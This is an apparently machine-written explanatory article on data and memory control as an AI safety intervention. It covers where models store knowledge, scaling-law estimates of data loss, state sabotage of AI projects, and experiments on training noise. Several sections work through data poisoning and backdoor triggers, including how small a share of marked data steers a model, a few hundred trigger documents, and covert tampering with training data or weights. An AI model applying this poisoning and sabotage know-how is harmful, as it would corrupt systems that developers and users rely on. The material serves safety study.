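# Controlling data and memory as a safety intervention for AI systems

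## Where an AI system keeps what it has learned

Controlling data and memory, as a safety measure for artificial intelligence (AI), means acting on the stored information that an AI system depends on. A developer or overseer might withhold certain material from the system, feed it damaged material, or delete what it has stored. The idea is appealing because if a system gets its abilities from data, whoever controls the data should have some control over the system. How much control they have depends on which store of information they act on and when, since an AI system keeps information in several places. Losing one of these stores can stop the system immediately, while the loss of another may go unnoticed for months.

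Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, and that can then answer questions, write software or operate other programs. One family of them, Olmo 3, is easy to follow from start to finish because its developers at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities released the data, the code and the saved copies from every stage along with the finished models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

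### From corpus to weights

Developers first assemble the training data, or corpus, which is the text the model will learn from. The Olmo team gathered web pages, academic PDFs and other sources, then removed duplicates, which left a pool of about 9 trillion tokens. A token is the unit in which a language model processes text, usually a word or a piece of one. For Claude, Anthropic's family of models, a token is about 3.5 characters of English, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The team drew a mix of roughly 6 trillion tokens from the pool for training, repeating some material and leaving some out. Data filtering, the removal of chosen material before the model is trained on it, happens at this stage.

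The model then goes through pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of learning. The model is a network of simple units in layers, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random. The training software feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more likely. It repeats this across trillions of tokens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes the same cycle of error and adjustment for all kinds of general-purpose AI, including models of images and sound.

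After pretraining, the model no longer needs the corpus. The computer answers a question by running it through the weights, without opening the files the model learned from. Everything the model can recite about chemistry or French history comes from those numbers. Anthropic's teaching material calls this "parametric memory", because weights are also called parameters. The knowledge is spread across the weights rather than stored in separate entries. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, a 2026 overview of how AI systems store experience, says that once a system has absorbed experience into its weights, people have trouble locating it, tracing where it came from or deleting one item of it.

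A freshly pretrained model continues text but follows instructions poorly, so developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Before fine-tuning, the Olmo team added two intermediate stages, one of 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and one that taught the model to handle long documents. They then trained it on sample answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which software rewards successful attempts. Each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines language-model training as such a chain, and notes that the last dataset is often orders of magnitude smaller than the first. Developers can thus use a small dataset to change how a model behaves, but someone else can later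 change it again in the same way.

The chain also produces checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights from which training or use can resume. They exist because large training runs crash. Ettinger and colleagues report that pretraining and the two intermediate stages took about 47 days for the 32-billion-weight model, including time lost to crashes and restarts. Without a checkpoint, a crash in the sixth week would have forced the team to start again from random weights.

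### What an agent keeps outside its weights

Some versions of Olmo 3 also learned function calling, so they can write a structured request, such as a search query or a command to run a program, which ordinary software then carries out. Such a model becomes an agent when it runs in a loop, where it receives the result of each request and writes the next one. In most deployed agents the weights stay fixed throughout, so anything the agent learns while working has to be stored outside them.

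An AI system keeps some of what it has learned in its context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. This includes the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of any tools. Olmo 3 can handle about 65,000 tokens. Some Claude models can handle up to a million, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*, which compares the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the training corpus. The text is lost when the session ends unless someone saves it.

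An AI system can save what it has learned in external memory, meaning files, notes or databases outside the weights that it writes to and reads from across sessions. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes an arrangement in which the model sends requests to create, read, edit or delete files in a memory directory, and the customer's application carries them out on storage the customer controls. The customer can therefore refuse a request, alter a file or empty the directory. Anthropic's software also adds a standing instruction telling the model that its context "might be reset at any moment" and that unrecorded progress may be lost.

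These files remain useful even with a larger context window. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a long context still doesn't store anything between sessions and lacks the usual ways to govern stored data, such as deletion and access control.

This division into weights, context and external store is common, and *AI Meets Brain* (2025) also uses it, but some cases don't fit it neatly. While a model reads, the computer also builds up intermediate values that are specific to that model and hard for people to inspect. These values normally disappear with the context and can be counted as part of it here. Some experimental agents also update their weights during use, so deleting their notes would leave part of what they learned from experience in place.

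### What stops when a store is lost

Suppose the Olmo team deleted its corpus tomorrow. The finished models would run exactly as before. The team would lose the ability to retrain from that data or to check what was in it, which matters a good deal for the next model and not at all for this one. (In this case other people have downloaded the corpus anyway.)

Deleting every copy of the weights ends the model, but developers can train a near-replacement as long as the corpus and the training code survive. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32-billion-weight reasoning model from start to finish takes about 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Erasing the weights while leaving the corpus intact therefore delays a replacement and adds the cost of retraining. That cost would be far higher for a leading commercial system, which the *International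 AI Safety Report 2026* estimates costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch.

Clearing an agent's context interrupts its work but doesn't remove its ability to do that work. The interruption may also be brief. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that at first kept an agent's session record, control software and workspace in one container, an isolated computing environment, so the session was lost when the container failed. The engineers then moved the session record outside the container. Now, if the control software crashes, a new copy reads the record and continues from the last event. Wiping an agent's working memory may therefore not stop it for long, because reliable systems are built to recover from that kind of loss.

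An agent without its external memory is still competent, but it has to relearn what it had already worked out during the task. How much this sets it back depends on how long the task has run.

### Withholding, corrupting, erasing

Three operations apply to all of these stores. Withholding information means keeping it from the system while it still exists elsewhere. Corrupting information means altering it so that the system works from something false or damaged. Corrupting the corpus is usually called data poisoning. Erasing information means destroying a stored copy.

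| Store | Operation | Immediate effect | Later effect | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Withhold | The model trains without the material | Possible gaps in knowledge or skill, which later training or documents in the context may fill | The developer, by filtering; publishers, by refusing access |
| Corpus | Corrupt | Often nothing visible | Possible errors or planted behaviour in the finished model | The developer; anyone whose text the developer collects |
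| Corpus | Erase | A finished model runs on; a training run that needs the data stops | No retraining or audit from that copy | Whoever holds the copy |
| Weights | Withhold | Users lose access | Access returns when the holder restores it | The developer, if nobody else has a copy |
| Weights | Corrupt | Anything from slightly worse answers to gibberish | Damage lasts until someone loads a clean copy or retrains | Anyone able to alter the copy in use |
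| Weights | Erase | That copy can no longer run once it leaves the machine's working memory | The model ends only if no other copy survives | Each holder, for their own copy |
| Checkpoints | Withhold | None for a finished model | Outsiders cannot resume from earlier stages | The developer, before release |
| Checkpoints | Corrupt | None until someone loads one | A resumed run inherits the damage | Anyone able to alter the saved files |
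| Checkpoints | Erase | None while training runs smoothly | A crash costs all work since the last surviving copy | Each holder, for their own copy |
| Context window | Withhold | The model works without that information | Usually none after the session | The operator or the user |
| Context window | Corrupt | Wrong answers or actions in that session | None, unless the agent saves the result or acts on it | The operator, the user, or the author of any page or message the agent reads |
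| Context window | Erase | The line of work breaks off | Work resumes if a log or notes survive | The operator, often the user |
| External memory | Withhold | The agent starts as if new to the job | The notes return with access | The operator |
| External memory | Corrupt | None until the agent reads the entry | The same error can recur in session after session | The operator, the agent, or anyone whose text the agent saves |
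| External memory | Erase | The agent loses its notes | The agent rebuilds them, or the operator restores a backup | The operator; the agent, where it has permission |

The last column matters as much as the effects. A stranger can corrupt a corpus or a context by publishing text that a developer or an agent happens to pick up, but cannot erase a company's weights without breaking in. The ability to change a store therefore does not always serve safety. Some of the easiest interventions are open to people with no responsibility for the system, and a careful developer will try to block them.

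### Disable, degrade, halt

People who talk about "stopping" an AI system through its data may mean disabling it, so that it can no longer do its tasks; degrading it, so that it does them worse; or halting it, so that it stops running or stops learning.

Halting, disabling and degrading an AI system are different outcomes. A model with badly scrambled weights may keep running and produce nonsense, which makes it disabled but not halted. An intact model that loses power is halted, but it will be as capable as before when someone turns it back on. A training run that runs out of data stops learning, but its latest checkpoint is a working model with everything it had learned up to then. Degrading is the vaguest of the three, since it covers both a system that gets one answer in fifty wrong and one that gets half of them wrong. It can also be the most dangerous outcome, if an operator keeps trusting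 a system without noticing that it has become unreliable.

Removing a single capability is a separate aim from disabling the whole system. A developer might leave dangerous biology out of the training data, or apply unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some knowledge. If this works, the model still runs, learns from further training and writes software as well as it did before. Success would therefore be little evidence about whether anyone could disable the whole system the same way, and removing a capability could still be useful even if that were impossible.

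Withdrawing a commercial model from service is usually a halt, and sometimes only a partial one. Anthropic retired its model Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service, as the company explains in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

### Sizes, copies and recall

A little arithmetic shows why erasure is harder than it sounds. Take a model with 13 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, which is 2 bytes:

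13 billion × 2 bytes = 26 billion bytes, or 26 gigabytes (GB).

Suppose it learned from 260 billion tokens, at about 4 bytes of text per token:

260 billion × 4 bytes = 1,040 billion bytes, or roughly 1 terabyte (TB).

The corpus is forty times the size of the model. (Four bytes per token is a round figure. At Anthropic's 3.5 characters per token, and one byte per character of plain English, the total would be 0.91 TB.) The ratio is much larger in current practice. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights, which take up 64 GB at the same precision, and its main pretraining run of 5.5 trillion tokens is about 22 TB. Context windows and notes are much smaller. A full context window of a million tokens is about 4 MB, and an agent's notes may be a few kilobytes.

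The 26 GB of weights took weeks of computing to produce, but they fit on a memory stick. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, they would take about three and a half minutes to copy and the terabyte of text a little over two hours, so size is not much of an obstacle to copying either. The corpus is bulky, but much of its raw material is on the public web, where another developer can collect it again. The weights are compact and expensive to produce, so copies of them matter most.

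A developer that keeps its weights private can use their size to help protect them. Anthropic says it limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights of its model Claude Opus 4, so that a theft would take long enough for someone to notice. At one megabit per second, copying those same 26 GB would take nearly two and a half days. The company also requires two people to authorise access to weights. While these measures work, the developer knows roughly where its copies are and could withdraw or erase them.

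Developers lose this control when they publish a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, "cannot be recalled once released". *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the developer of a closed model can patch it or pull it from distribution, whereas open weights can spread quickly and irreversibly. A hosting site can take down its own file, but not the copies people have already downloaded. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a partial measure for an open model family. Its developers ask users to accept a use policy before downloading, which also gives the developers a way to send them updates, though users can still keep the old version.

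Deleting a model is harder when developers have also released checkpoints, the copies saved during training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes an earlier Olmo generation, which includes a 13-billion-weight model and was released with thousands of checkpoints and the full training data. A late checkpoint is nearly as capable as the finished model, and anyone who has one can complete the training, so an order to delete "the model" would achieve very little if it covered only the final file.

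Private developers have their own reasons to keep old weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, partly so that it can make those models available again.

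## What theory predicts about losing data or memory

Some predictions about how losing data affects an AI system don't require removing the data and observing the result. A philosopher asked in 2014 whether people could keep a very capable system safe by limiting what it knows. Machine-learning researchers have since found a formula for how a model's errors grow as its training data shrinks, and proved a theorem about how few people can influence a model by altering the data they supply. Most recently, three authors argued that governments could restrain one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects, partly by targeting their data and weights. These arguments reach quite different conclusions, mainly because they concern different kinds of loss.

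### Stunting

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that far exceeds human ability, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "stunting" to mean limiting a system's intellectual faculties or its access to information. Examples include running it on slow hardware, giving it little memory or restricting what it can read. John Danaher's summary of the book for the IEET, a think tank on ethics and technology, lists stunting with three other ways to control what an AI can do: boxing (confining it), incentive design (arranging things so that cooperation pays) and tripwires (checks that shut it down at signs of danger). Bostrom thought people would have to put any such measure in place before the system became superintelligent, because afterwards they might be unable to constrain it.

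Bostrom himself had doubts about stunting, because a very capable system might infer a great deal from very little. Even without outside data, it could learn about its designers by studying its own code and hardware. Developers could limit the system further, but it may then be of little use. Some level of limitation may leave a system both useful and safely ignorant, but Bostrom saw no reliable way to find that level in advance.

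The seriousness of the first doubt depends on what the developer withholds. A system with enough knowledge of chemistry might work out the properties of a compound missing from its data, since those properties follow from general laws. It can't work out a randomly chosen password, or which warehouse holds a particular shipment, because its other information doesn't determine the answer. Withholding should therefore work better for arbitrary facts than for science, but much of the knowledge that worries safety researchers is scientific.

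The doubt about usefulness applies mostly to limits on the whole system, and much less to leaving out one dangerous subject. Bostrom was writing about a hypothetical mind that learns from very little data, whereas current language models learn from trillions of tokens. Losing data therefore seems to harm them more, and there is a formula for how much more.

### What half the data is worth

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then fitted a formula, known as a scaling law, to the results:

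L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens processed in training. The other letters are constants the researchers estimated from their runs.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, even with ideal training. B/D^b is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. Removing data changes only this last term.

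Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. They also trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Putting those numbers into the formula gives:

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.937

With half the data, the last term grows by a factor of 2^0.28, or about 1.21:

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.198 = 1.972

The loss rises by 1.8%, which means the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the correct next token falls from about 14.4% to 13.9%. So a saboteur or regulator who destroyed 700 billion randomly chosen tokens would barely change this measure.

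The developer could offset part of that increase by doubling the number of weights when it halves the tokens, which would keep the amount of computing about the same and leave the loss only 0.9% above the original. If it kept the whole corpus instead, it would have to shrink the model from 70 billion weights to about 25 billion to raise the loss as much as losing half the data would.

Later researchers got different constants. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to results from C4, a corpus of web text, and assumed that the two exponents were equal. Both came out at about 0.353. The estimated cost of losing data is lower with these constants:

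| Data kept | Tokens | Rise in loss, 2022 constants | Rise in loss, 2023 refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 700 billion | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| One tenth | 140 billion | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| One hundredth | 14 billion | 22% | 16% |

The bottom row is the least reliable. The runs behind the 2022 formula used models of up to about 16 billion weights, and nobody in that study trained a 70-billion-weight model on so little text. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula predicts poorly when fit to small runs and applied to much larger ones, and that the errors grow with the gap in compute. The "about 2%" for half the data is a reasonable guide to the size of the effect, but the decimal means little.

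Current developers often have more data to spare than Chinchilla's developers did. Hoffmann and colleagues' results led to a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per weight. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that one ratio can serve for models of many sizes because the best ratio hardly changes with the amount of computing when the two exponents are nearly equal. But the rule only gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Developers who want a small model that is cheap to run train it on far more data. The larger Olmo 3 model had about 172 tokens per weight in its main pretraining run. The 2022 constants may well not apply to its different corpus, but if they did, losing half of those tokens would raise its loss by about 1.2%.

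A small change in loss can still come with a noticeable change in what a model can do. Chinchilla's predecessor, Gopher, had 280 billion weights but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, using about the same amount of computing as Chinchilla. The formula gives Gopher a loss about 3% higher than Chinchilla's. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher. The models differed in more than their data, so the gap can't be attributed to data alone, but it suggests that a 2% increase in loss doesn't necessarily mean a model is only 2% less able.

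Average loss can also hide a model's ignorance of an entire subject. Suppose one token in 10,000 concerns a certain branch of biology, and a model trained without that material has three times the usual loss on it. The model would be nearly useless in that field, yet its average loss would rise by only about 0.02%. The formula counts tokens regardless of subject and has no term for false text, so it can help estimate the effect of a random shortage of data, but not of careful filtering or poisoning.

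### When a few contributors can steer a model

People who supply data can also change it, and *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) contains a theorem about how many of them it takes to influence a model trained on it. Its motivating example is gig workers who want some influence over the platform that ranks them. A firm trains a classifier, a program that assigns a label to each example, such as "web developer" to a résumé. A group of contributors agrees to add a marker to its examples and give them all the same target label. The group succeeds if the trained classifier gives that label to other examples when the marker is added to them. This is the same mechanism as a backdoor.

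The theorem gives a minimum for the group's success rate S:

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × Δ × ξ − ε/(1 − ε)

- α is the group's share of the training data.
- ξ is the largest share of ordinary data that may already carry the marker. A rare marker has a small ξ.
- Δ is the strength of the competition. At each marked example, take the probability of the likeliest label in ordinary data and subtract the probability of the target label. Δ is the largest such gap, so it is at most 1.
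- ε measures how far the classifier falls short of the ideal. The classifier must be the best possible one for some distribution of data that differs from the real one by at most ε, where the difference is the largest disagreement between the two about the probability of any event.

Take a dataset of 100,000 examples in which the group supplies 500, so α = 0.005. Let ε = 0.01 and assume the worst about the competition, Δ = 1. If the marker is very rare and occurs in one ordinary example out of 10,000, then:

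S ≥ 1 − 199 × 1 × 0.0001 − 0.0101 = 0.97

A group making up half a percent of the contributors controls the outcome at least 97% of the time, because it has 500 examples with the marker and only about ten ordinary examples carry it.

Now suppose the same group picks a common phrase that appears in one ordinary example out of 20:

S ≥ 1 − 199 × 1 × 0.05 − 0.0101 = −8.96

A success rate can't be negative, so here the theorem guarantees nothing, but it doesn't prove that the group will fail. The group does fail in a simple case where all marked examples look alike to the classifier and every ordinary marked example has the same rival label. Those 4,975 ordinary examples outnumber the group's 500, so a near-ideal classifier predicts the rival label. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) restates the bound in much this form, comparing the weight of the group's data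 with the lead of the rival label at each marked point. Under the original theorem, the group would need about 36% of the data to guarantee 90% success with the common phrase, and about 0.11% with the rare marker.

The guarantee weakens if contributors can change their text but not their labels. Then only members whose examples already have the target label can help, and the bound becomes:

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − p)/(pα)) × ξ − ε/(1 − ε)

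where p is the lowest probability that the target label has for any ordinary example. With the rare marker and p = 0.1, the group of 500 is still sure of about 81%. With p = 0.01 it is sure of nothing.

Hardt and colleagues checked the theory by training a small language model more than 2,000 times on 25,000 résumés from a freelancing platform. When the group could change both text and labels, it reliably controlled the model's predictions with fewer than 125 résumés, under 0.5% of the data. When it could change only the text, it needed about 10% of the résumés in the target category to get that category among the predicted skills, and it could not consistently make that category the top prediction. Longer training made both strategies work better, as the theorem predicts for a classifier closer to the ideal.

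These results are about steering a model, but a safety intervention might need to stop one. The theorem assumes that the group moves its own data onto the marked examples. The proportions of the labels among unmarked examples stay the same, so an ideal classifier gives the same answers on them as before. A planted marker therefore does not disable the system in ordinary use.

Broad damage takes many more people. Suppose the group spreads wrong labels evenly over ordinary examples. Where the right answer is clear-cut, the group must supply more than half of the data before an ideal classifier changes its prediction. Where ordinary labels already split 60 to 40, about 17% is enough. Making a classifier ignore an informative feature also takes a large share of the data. Hardt and colleagues have a separate bound for that aim, which depends on how much the feature changes the probabilities of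 the labels. If it changes them by an average of one percentage point, the bound requires about 18% of the data for 90% success (again with ε = 0.01).

Forming the group is also a problem, because people can benefit without taking part. In Hardt and colleagues' simple model, where joining costs c and outsiders get a share γ of the benefit, joining is rational only once the group's success exceeds c/(1 − γ). If joining costs 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, success must already be above 0.4. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) also lists free-riding as an obstacle, along with the properties of the learning algorithm. There may also be rival groups, and *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extends the theory to several groups whose sizes and aims interact. Two groups that attach different labels to the same marker would partly cancel each other's effects.

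### Sabotage as deterrence

Governments can coordinate more easily than freelancers, and could reach data and weights that outsiders can't. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage by states could keep the peace. If one state is close to building a superintelligence, its rivals have reason to sabotage the project, because losing control of the system would endanger every other state and keeping control could let that state dominate them. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to race. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and they think it already describes the position of the leading powers.

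Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that starts with spying. Next is covert sabotage, which includes tampering with training data or weights so that a project ends up with a disappointing model. Higher up are open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then physical strikes, then wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues favour covert methods where possible. Training runs are hard to predict even without interference, so a developer might attribute a poor result to bad luck.

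If a developer can't tell sabotage from bad luck, the attacker may also struggle to know how much harm it did. The two earlier results also suggest that quiet corruption is hard to scale up, because random losses do little and broad damage to a classifier takes a large share of false data. Tampering with weights is more direct, but a developer who notices can go back to a clean checkpoint and lose only the time since then. None of this rules out a cleverer attack, and the paper doesn't rely on data alone. Its plan for keeping AI from terrorists relies most on controlling chips, partly because physical objects are easier to control than data and algorithms. It also calls for developers to guard weights well enough to stop terrorists and rogue insiders, but regards protection against a superpower as implausible.

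*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers much of the criticism of the proposal. The objection most relevant to data comes from Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues, who argued that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. David Abecassis similarly argued that the threatened loss is too small. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can be useful even if the race continues, since a state may choose less risky methods or spend money on defences that it would otherwise have spent on research. This reply is reasonable but concedes part of the objection, because slowing a rival is a more modest aim than deterring it. Hendrycks and Khoja add that they expect deterrence to work in practice.

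Other critics doubted that states would know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold warned that governments can't see rival projects well and that a sudden advance might catch them off guard. Rehman and colleagues feared premature attacks based on bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both dangers but attribute them to the race for superintelligence itself, and they think inspections and agreed escalation steps would reduce them. Abecassis argued that once AI systems begin to design their successors without human help, events might move too fast for states to respond, perhaps within days or weeks. The reply is that most projections put this process at months to years, but nobody can yet settle which forecast is right.

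Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question the nuclear analogy, because a victim of sabotage may not know whom to blame and retaliation is less certain. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM depends on stopping a project before it succeeds, so it needs neither retaliation nor an identified culprit. A forum post, *Superintelligence Strategy A Pragmatic Path to Doom*, objects that MAIM's proponents treat something close to a "hot war" as normal while dismissing a negotiated pause as unrealistic. They dismiss the pause because they think it would not hold without verification or the threat of force. Whether sabotage would be more stable is a political judgement, and knowing how easily data can be corrupted would inform only a small part of it.

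### Predictions that experiments can check

The scaling law gives the most direct test. Researchers can train the same model on a full corpus and on a random half of it, then check whether the loss rises by a percent or two, as the law predicts. If particular skills collapse while the average loss barely changes, the law is a poor guide to disabling a system, even if it predicts the loss correctly.

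In discussing stunting, Bostrom argued that a capable AI could infer information withheld from it. If he was right, filtering a subject out of training data should become less effective as models improve, because more capable models should recover more of the missing material from what they know of neighbouring fields. They should recover knowledge that follows from general principles faster than isolated facts.

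The theorem predicts that a rare marker needs only a tiny share of poisoned data and leaves ordinary behaviour alone, while general degradation needs a much larger share. Experiments that train models on junk text bear on the prediction about general degradation. There is still disagreement about whether the amount of poisoned data needed for a marker grows with the corpus. In Hardt and colleagues' theorem, the group needs a certain share of the data, so with the same marker it would need ten times as many examples in a corpus ten times the size. However, they cite Manoj and Blum (2021), which found that a fixed number of examples can be enough if the model has sufficient capacity to memorise them. The difference is enormous for a corpus of trillions of tokens.

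For MAIM, experiments can at least measure how much corruption a training run survives, how soon the developers notice and how much work they lose by returning to a clean checkpoint.

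## Experiments that corrupt training data

Researchers have corrupted training data in two ways. Some mix in large amounts of junk to see how much a model can tolerate, and others plant a small number of documents meant to teach the model one particular behaviour. Models tolerate a great deal of junk. A few hundred planted documents can teach a behaviour to a model with 13 billion weights, but they leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged. Disabling a model by corrupting its training data would therefore take an enormous amount of junk, if it can be done at all.

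### Random noise

*Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (Ru, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested how random tokens in the training data affect a language model. The team trained copies of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, on about 8 billion tokens of web text, with random tokens making up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data. On clean test text, 5% noise raised the loss by only about 0.2% and 20% noise by about 1%, and the loss kept falling as training went on. Part of the increase arose because all the models trained for the same number of steps, so those with noisy data saw less real text. The gap narrowed when the team compared models that had seen equal amounts of real text.

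This is probably because random tokens look nothing like text, so a model can learn to make vague predictions after gibberish without changing what it predicts after an English sentence. Ru and colleagues proved that if noise and clean text never begin the same way, a small enough share of noise leaves the best possible model unchanged.

Loss may not reflect some kinds of damage, so the team also tested the models on four text-classification tasks. Those trained with 20% noise did about as well as those trained on clean text. Another model was trained on a different kind of noise, which clustered in a narrow range of tokens. It had a lower loss than the model with 5% random noise, but scored about 1.4 points worse on average with a simple classifier on top. The difference disappeared with a slightly more complex classifier, so this is weak evidence of damage that loss doesn't show.

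Noise does more harm when the model can't tell where it will occur. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025), Peng and Jin substituted random tokens for up to half of those GPT-2 had to predict, while keeping the amount of correct text constant. The test loss rose from 2.87 to 3.59, which they call a modest increase. It means the typical probability of the correct token fell from 5.7% to 2.8%.

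Loss on clean text rose by 0.72, which is close to what hedging alone would produce. If half of the answers are random and nothing shows which half, a perfect learner has to reserve half of its probability for noise, spread over some 50,000 tokens. This raises its loss on clean text by the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69. If hedging explains the rise, the model had learned the language almost as well as before, and a little clean training might undo most of the damage.

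Programs that draw an image to match a label did much worse. With half of the labels wrong, the share of pictures that matched the requested label fell from 94% to 41% on a dataset with ten categories, though picture quality hardly changed. But an image classifier with 1,000 categories scored slightly higher with half of its labels wrong (74.8% against 73.8%), which Peng and Jin attribute to its extra training.

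The classifier's result fits the earlier point about majorities, since a correct label given to half of the examples is still far more common than any of the 999 wrong ones. An image generator, however, reproduces the whole mixture, including the errors. Real classifiers fall short of the ideal when they have less data, and the accuracy of one with ten categories dropped from 95% to 85%.

### When training breaks down

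Peng and Jin also found that heavy noise could stop GPT-2 from learning properly. They prevented this by enlarging the batch, which is the group of examples the software averages over each time it adjusts the weights. They had to double the batch size when a third of the data was corrupted, and multiply it by twelve when half was corrupted.

In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) studied training runs that diverge, meaning the loss climbs and stays high instead of falling. They trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion weights and repeated each set-up 20 times with different random seeds. No run diverged on clean data. At 540 million weights, no run diverged with 30% noise and every run did with 70%. Larger models diverged more easily, especially those with more layers. A model with 2.5 billion weights in 35 layers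 diverged in 3 of its 20 runs with only 5% noise.

Ru and colleagues had seen no divergence at 20% noise, but they used smaller models and drew their random tokens from the model's whole vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues found that noise drawn from a small part of the vocabulary causes far more divergence.

Of all the effects in these experiments, divergence comes closest to halting a system through its data. A saboteur would struggle to rely on it, because a developer who watches the loss will notice and can return to a checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues also found an internal measurement that separates at-risk set-ups from safe ones after 1,000 steps. It also helps to distinguish noisy data from another common cause of divergence. In their 540-million-weight models, QK-layernorm, a known stabilising technique that limits the growth of certain internal values, prevented every divergence, even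 at 70% noise. Cleaning the data worked better still, because noisier data led to a higher final loss even in stable runs.

Developers may also be able to prepare a model for noisy training data. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models briefly on artificial sequences before ordinary pretraining. After training on 65 million tokens of these sequences, a model with a billion weights needed up to 49% fewer tokens of natural text to match the final loss of a model without this initial training.

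### Junk in bulk

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) tests what happens if a developer keeps training, which the experiments so far leave open. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from pre-2023 pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion weights, repeating the same text many times, to find the lowest loss each dataset could give, however much computing that took.

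The first experiment tested the effect of the junk already in web text. Developers usually filter this text heavily, and one standard procedure kept only 2.1% of the pool. The smallest model did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered pool. With enough training, though, models with 330 million or more weights did better on the unfiltered pool than on any of the five filtered versions.

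Mohri and colleagues then added two kinds of artificial junk to the pool: random strings of letters, and more web documents with their words shuffled, in amounts of up to eight times the original pool. The 15-million-weight model did worse with any amount of junk. At 330 million weights, all but one of the models trained with shuffled text overtook the model trained on the pool alone after about 11 billion training tokens. The exception, which had eight times as much shuffled text as real text, was still behind when the team stopped at 100 billion tokens, but its loss was still falling and they expect it would have caught up. With random strings, the gap shrank as the models grew but did not fully close.

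Shuffled documents still carry some information. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains "France" and "Paris", so the larger datasets also contained new information. The random strings are a better test of worthless text. Adding a small amount of them, equal to 20% of the pool, helped slightly, but in general the larger models did not improve and lost little performance.

Junk of this kind mainly makes training more expensive. If there is eight times as much junk as real text, eight-ninths of the training is spent on junk, and the developer has to pay for the extra computing. Filtering avoids much of that cost. Mohri and colleagues project that a developer would need about 10^30 arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times the largest training run they cite, before a full 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl became more useful than a filtered one. Below that scale,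 developers already have reason to filter, and doing so will remove much of the crude junk.

Mohri and colleagues make an exception for false text that looks just like good text. They expect that a model will learn the wrong capital of France if "The capital of France is Copenhagen" appears often enough in its training data, since nothing in the sentence marks it as junk. In their theoretical sketch, a large model's answer is something like a vote among its training examples, in which those most similar to the question count most. False examples close to the question can therefore change the answer.

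They didn't train a model on such text, but used a language model to compare web documents with known answers in four academic subjects. Most documents neither confirmed nor contradicted the answer, but those that confirmed it outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least 12 to 1. This helps explain why unfiltered web text did so little harm, but the check was small, and someone could change the ratio by deliberately writing false documents.

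### A few hundred poisoned documents

Targeted poisoning needs far less data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

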